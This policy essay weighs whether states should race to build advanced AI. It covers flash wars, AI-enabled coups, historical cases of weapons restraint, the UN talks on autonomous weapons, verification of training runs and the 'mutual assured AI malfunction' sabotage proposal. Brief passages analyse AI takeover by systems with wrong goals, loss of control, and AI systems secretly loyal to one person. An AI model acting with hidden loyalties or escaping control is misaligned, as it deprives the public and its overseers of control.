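Kreps is right that uncertainty about a rival's progress is dangerous, but racing gives each side a reason to hide its work. She acknowledges that an open country could lose ground to a secretive one, and calls this a genuine prisoner's dilemma. Her argument therefore supports fast progress that rivals can observe rather than a race to be first. Some of the measures she suggests, such as published evaluations, would also reduce uncertainty if progress were slow.

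Her main historical example, the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, raises another problem. The superpowers were deeply unsure of each other in those years, as she notes, but the crises came after the United States had built the atomic bomb, so the arrival of the technology did not end the uncertainty. Governments had to learn to live with it, and they set up a hotline only after the Cuban crisis had frightened them.

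Faster progress would leave less time for that kind of learning. Brundage warns of a "flash war", named after the 2010 stock-market "flash crash". In a flash war, automated systems on both sides would react to each other so quickly that a small clash became a large one before anyone understood what was happening. This could happen even if each system did exactly what its designers told it to do. Preventing it would take agreed procedures and communication links, and Brundage saw little public evidence in 2025 that governments had begun to prepare them.

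### Who commands an obedient army?

AI that reliably obeys makes it easier for one person to seize power. A president attempting a coup today would need the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, some of whom would refuse, whereas robots could be built never to refuse. Aschenbrenner describes this danger mainly in dictatorships, but he also writes that "anyone" will find it hard to resist using such power.

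Fearon argues that if AGI really gave its owner godlike abilities, racing to get it would make little sense, because no system of accountability could be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it. He cites work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on "AI-enabled coups", in which a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI project controls AI systems secretly loyal to that one person.

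Supporters of a race can reply that it is better for a democracy to have this power than a dictatorship, because a democracy at least has courts and elections. That is reasonable, but those checks work partly because a government depends on people who can refuse orders or tell a journalist about them. A government that relied on machines would need new checks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that legislatures and other institutions need time and openness to adapt, and that a race reduces both. Someone who fears dictatorship therefore has reason to want to stay ahead of China, but also to oppose automating the army and police before the law is ready.

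### Fielding weapons and racing to superintelligence

The obvious objection is that China might race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no government can be certain of that, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. Their reply is a good one as long as China's plans are unsettled, but they don't say what a country should do if it were certain that China would race.

Their argument is also somewhat less persuasive to a government that doubts the danger. They describe five ways AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and such a government can dismiss one of them, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. It would still have to consider misuse by whoever controls AGI, preventive war, and a chain of disruptions that ends in social collapse. These dangers make racing to superintelligence a poor bet unless a government is fairly confident that a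 lead would be decisive and lasting.

Fielding proven systems quickly is much easier to justify. A guidance kit that helps a drone hit its target despite jamming is useful even if the enemy has the same kit. Soldiers can test it on a range and stop using it if it fails. A rival that learns about it has a reason to buy its own, but little reason to bomb a data centre.

Haste creates military risks besides unreliable weapons. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that clever adversaries can manipulate frontier AI systems. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, warns that sharing data widely gives spies more to steal and that installing new models within 30 days could make the military depend on a few suppliers. It recommends "safe speed", under which officials would have to keep evaluating a system whenever they waive a rule, and the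 Pentagon would track how long it takes to go back to an earlier version. These precautions need not cause long delays.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare for advanced AI without trying either to win the race or to slow it down. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. This should appeal to a government that doubts the danger, because much of the preparation would be useful whether AGI arrived next year or never.

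Cyber operations benefit most from a better general-purpose model, so they are where fielding AI is hardest to separate from racing to build more advanced AI. Even there, an agency needs a model about as good as the enemy's, and the people and computers to use it, far more than it needs its country to build superintelligence first.

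## Have states held back from weapons they wanted?

In the twentieth century, governments built some weapons despite serious warnings and gave up others that their armed forces wanted to keep. These cases help test the robustness claim, that military demand would speed up AI development whatever the danger.

### The atomic bomb

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few physicists at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might function. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe checked Teller's assumptions and found the idea extremely unlikely, and the work continued.

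Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the gas would lose as radiation. Even with pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen fuses, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. No bomb then planned could heat enough air to anything like that temperature. The three physicists still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data.

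According to a popular story, the physicists also set an acceptable level of risk. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, and wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the world had been above about three in a million. The calculated chance was supposedly slightly lower. Bethe later insisted that there had never been such a probability, because the reaction was impossible. The 1946 report fits Bethe's account better, since it contains an energy balance and no odds. The story also conflicts with Compton's memoir, in which he wrote that he would accept no chance at all.

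The Manhattan Project's scientists investigated the danger of extinction and concluded that it was negligible, so the project did not knowingly gamble with it. Nobody knows what the government would have done if they had found otherwise. The scientists could also have been wrong, as American physicists were in 1954 when they expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. AI researchers are in a worse position than Konopinski's team because they have no accepted theory for calculating the chance of losing control of AI and have to rely on surveys of expert opinion.

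The Manhattan Project shows how a weapons programme can continue after its original purpose is gone. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. In late 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos, and he seems to have been the only scientist to leave for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test followed in July. The United States still had a military use for the bomb because it was fighting Japan, but hardly anyone with power over the project treated Germany's failure as a reason to reconsider it. An AI programme that a government justified by pointing to China might likewise continue after good evidence that China was not racing.

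### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October, a committee of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, which advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Most of them wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a rival's test, and that it could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

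President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950. By most accounts the final meeting lasted about seven minutes, and he mainly wanted to know whether the Russians could build one too. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb nine months later.

The hydrogen bomb is the strongest case here for the robustness claim. The US government's experts warned that the weapon endangered humanity, and the government went ahead without trying the pledge they suggested. The pledge might well have failed, since Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. But the physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited to see whether the pledge worked.

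Even so, a hydrogen bomb destroys cities only if somebody decides to use it. Truman could approve the weapon and hope he would never have to use it. A government building superintelligence could not rely on the same hope, because it could lose control of the system without anyone deciding to attack.

### Giving up biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and had the American stockpile destroyed. He said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause global epidemics. The worry about AI is similar, that the harm from using it as a weapon might spread beyond the enemy.

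Nixon also had more ordinary reasons. Biological weapons take days to incapacitate anyone, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it did not want to show poorer countries how to make a cheap substitute. Protesters were objecting to the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve-gas trial, which made Congress more suspicious of chemical and biological weapons programs.

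Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could cover enormous areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option. But Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to end the programme, so Nixon did not have to overrule the entire Pentagon.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

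This case counts against the strongest version of the robustness claim, because fear of uncontrollable effects helped persuade a state to give up a weapon. It also shows how badly an agreement without inspections can fail. The United States could tolerate cheating because it had nuclear weapons, but a government that thought superintelligence would overcome nuclear weapons could not rely on them in the same way.

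### The treaty on missile defences

In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit defences against nuclear missiles. McNamara argued that if one side built a shield, the other would build more missiles to get through it. Kosygin thought it absurd to object to a purely defensive weapon. Five years later, the Soviet Union signed a treaty with the United States that limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each. The two countries later reduced the limit to one site each.

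Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that the American programme was worth stopping. The missile defences were also expensive, and decoys might have defeated them. Many Americans did not want nuclear-tipped interceptors near their cities, and in 1969 the programme survived a Senate vote only because the vice president broke the tie.

Compliance was fairly easy to check because missile defence needs enormous radars, which satellites can see. In 1983 American satellites spotted one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against countries such as North Korea.

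### What separated these cases

| Decision | Apparent military value | Could a rival check? | Shared danger | Politics at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950: built | Very high | Tests, probably; research, no | Nuclear war | Strong pressure to match the Soviet Union |
| Biological weapons, 1969: renounced | Low for a nuclear power | No | Epidemics | Public and congressional suspicion |
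| Missile defences, 1972: limited | Doubtful | Yes, by satellite | A costlier arms race | A nearly even split in the Senate |

A weapon's military value seems to have mattered most in whether states held back. The United States gave up biological weapons because it had little need for them, even though it had no way to check whether other countries did the same. It never seriously explored a pledge on the hydrogen bomb, even though tests were likely to be detectable. Inspection matters most for weapons of intermediate value, which are useful enough to tempt a state to cheat but not so useful that governments refuse to discuss limits.

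These few decisions all involved the same two superpowers, so they are a weak basis for a general law. States can also abandon restraint when threats change. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they feared a Russian invasion.

Whether states will hold back from AI depends on what they are asked to give up. Current models are useful for hacking and for sorting intelligence, and no military is likely to renounce them. A superintelligence that its owner could not control would have no military value and would endanger its owner as much as the enemy. Officials who believe control might fail will therefore see it as similar to a biological weapon, while those who expect to control it will see it as closer to the hydrogen bomb.

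Domestic politics gives reasons both to expect and to doubt similar restraint on AI. Biological weapons had no large industry behind them, whereas some of the world's richest companies have staked hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Nixon's critics could also point to some vivid accidents, while opponents of superintelligence so far have only smaller ones. But Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for that position, commissioned the polling, though a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding.

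### The talks on autonomous weapons

States are unlikely to hold back from autonomous weapons. The weapons are already useful, they mainly endanger the enemy, and an army can change how autonomous a drone is by updating its software. Several leading military powers have resisted binding limits, as one would expect.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In 1995 the members agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely, though armies had plenty of other ways to disable soldiers.

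In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But at a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented the 128 members of a UN arms convention from authorising treaty negotiations, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. An expert group will instead draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide after that whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover the technology.

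In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, says the agreed wording is deliberately ambiguous. The group is to "elaborate" an instrument, not "negotiate" one, and Russia had a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" removed. Any single member can still block the result.

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. On 6 November 2025 its disarmament committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. American opposition was new, since only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had voted against a similar resolution a year earlier (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The vote in favour rose to 163 in October 2026.

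Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls the resolution "a modest approach" because it only asked members of the convention to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation". A state could therefore vote for it without supporting a ban. During the Geneva conference, the campaign counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. That is still a large majority of the convention's members, but it doesn't include the countries whose agreement would matter most.

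China, India, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine were among the countries that abstained in 2024. Poland and the three Baltic states also abstained, and soon afterwards moved to leave the landmine treaty. Fear of a dangerous neighbour seems to make governments reluctant to limit their weapons even when they don't want to dominate anyone.

American objections now go beyond particular weapons. On the day of the 156-state vote, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed a separate resolution calling for international discussion of military AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but this time its delegation said the resolution risked "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States also opposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, although American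 governments have promised elsewhere to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. None of these texts would have taken a weapon away from the United States, so the votes reflect the Trump administration's dislike of global AI rules at least as much as military need.

Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one without the holdouts, as they did in the Oslo Process that banned cluster munitions in 2008. Rauf thinks whether they do depends on what the next two years of drafting produce. Such a treaty might make the weapons less respectable and harder to sell. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban on cluster munitions, and Russia and Ukraine have both used them in their war.

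### What inspectors could check about AI training

Training a frontier model is much harder to hide than changing a drone's software. It takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Satellites can photograph the construction, the power lines and the cooling equipment. Only a few factories can make the best chips, so governments could record where each batch goes, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium.

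But a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. During training, the chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would later give a record of the training to inspectors, who would rerun randomly chosen segments to see whether the results matched.

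If a developer falsified 5% of the segments and inspectors reran 100 segments at random, they would have a 99.4% chance of picking at least one false segment. For a record of 10,000 segments, this would take only 1% of the original computing. The comparison would need some tolerance, because large computations do not always give exactly the same result twice.

This method works only on chips the inspectors know about. A country that secretly kept 10,000 chips of the kind American companies used in 2023 could do roughly as much computation in three months as went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year. That would seriously breach a strict ban, but it would be far too little computation to match a frontier model today. The limits would have to become stricter over time, because better methods keep reducing the computation a given ability requires.

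*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that governments could verify many possible agreements on large-scale AI. Inspectors could combine checks on chips with monitoring devices in data centres, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several methods at once. Some of the methods need more research, and much of the technology still has to be built and tested against people trying to fool it.

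Secrecy also makes inspection difficult. Neither the United States nor China would want the other's inspectors to copy its models. Inspectors might work on sealed computers that reveal only whether the developer complied, but both governments would have to trust the computers. Intrusive inspection has a precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors spent years outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

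Some promises would remain almost impossible to check. Inspectors could confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size, but not that researchers had stopped looking for more efficient methods. They also couldn't confirm that a model was safe, since even developers don't know how to do that. A limit on computing is therefore a more realistic basis for an agreement than a promise to be careful. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could eventually help monitor arms-control agreements, but a government would need the agreement before then.

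### Deterrence by sabotage

A country might also hold back because it expects its rivals to sabotage whatever it builds. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this idea with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

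If the United States appeared to be making a bid for superintelligence, China would have reason to stop it, because China would face domination if the Americans could control the result and a shared catastrophe if they couldn't. China could begin by spying and then secretly corrupt the training. If that failed, it could attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the building. The United States could do the same to China. If both expect this, neither has much to gain from a sudden bid for dominance.

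Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation largely exists already and that governments should make it more stable. They recommend that governments explain in advance what would provoke an attack, build large data centres away from cities, and give rivals enough information to prevent mistaken attacks.

The proposal's great advantage over an appeal to caution is that it could restrain a government that does not believe humans could lose control of AI. A president who considers the risk of extinction a hoax might still worry about losing a $27 billion data centre.

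The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading, though. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, because of what its rival might be about to build. This is more like Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, also delayed a nuclear programme without ending it. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

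Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states could foresee a bid for superintelligence or reliably stop it. A developer could spread its work across many sites and keep copies of its model elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues also think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

Deciding what should provoke an attack is also hard. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI systems that improve AI with little human help, but companies already use AI agents to do much of their engineering. If the threshold is too low, a government would have to attack ordinary commercial research, and if it is too high, the warning may come too late. Fear of sabotage could also lead countries to put data centres underground, which would make inspection harder.

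Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can work without perfect information or an exact red line. A state seeking dominance would have to keep its project secret and protected until it succeeded, whereas its rival might need only one good source inside. That is a fair reply while laboratories remain vulnerable to spies, but it becomes weaker as their security improves, which most people worried about theft or terrorism want.

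Deterrence would also have to keep working for as long as anyone could build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that deterrence is nearly certain to fail in the long run, and that the absence of nuclear war so far has made governments complacent about it. A single false alarm could lead one nuclear power to bomb another's data centre.

The threat of sabotage would be safer if it were used to enforce an agreed limit. If a government accepted a cap on training and then expelled the inspectors, its rivals would have a clear warning while there might still be time to negotiate. Without a cap, they would have to decide whether to attack based on intercepted messages and satellite images of a data center.
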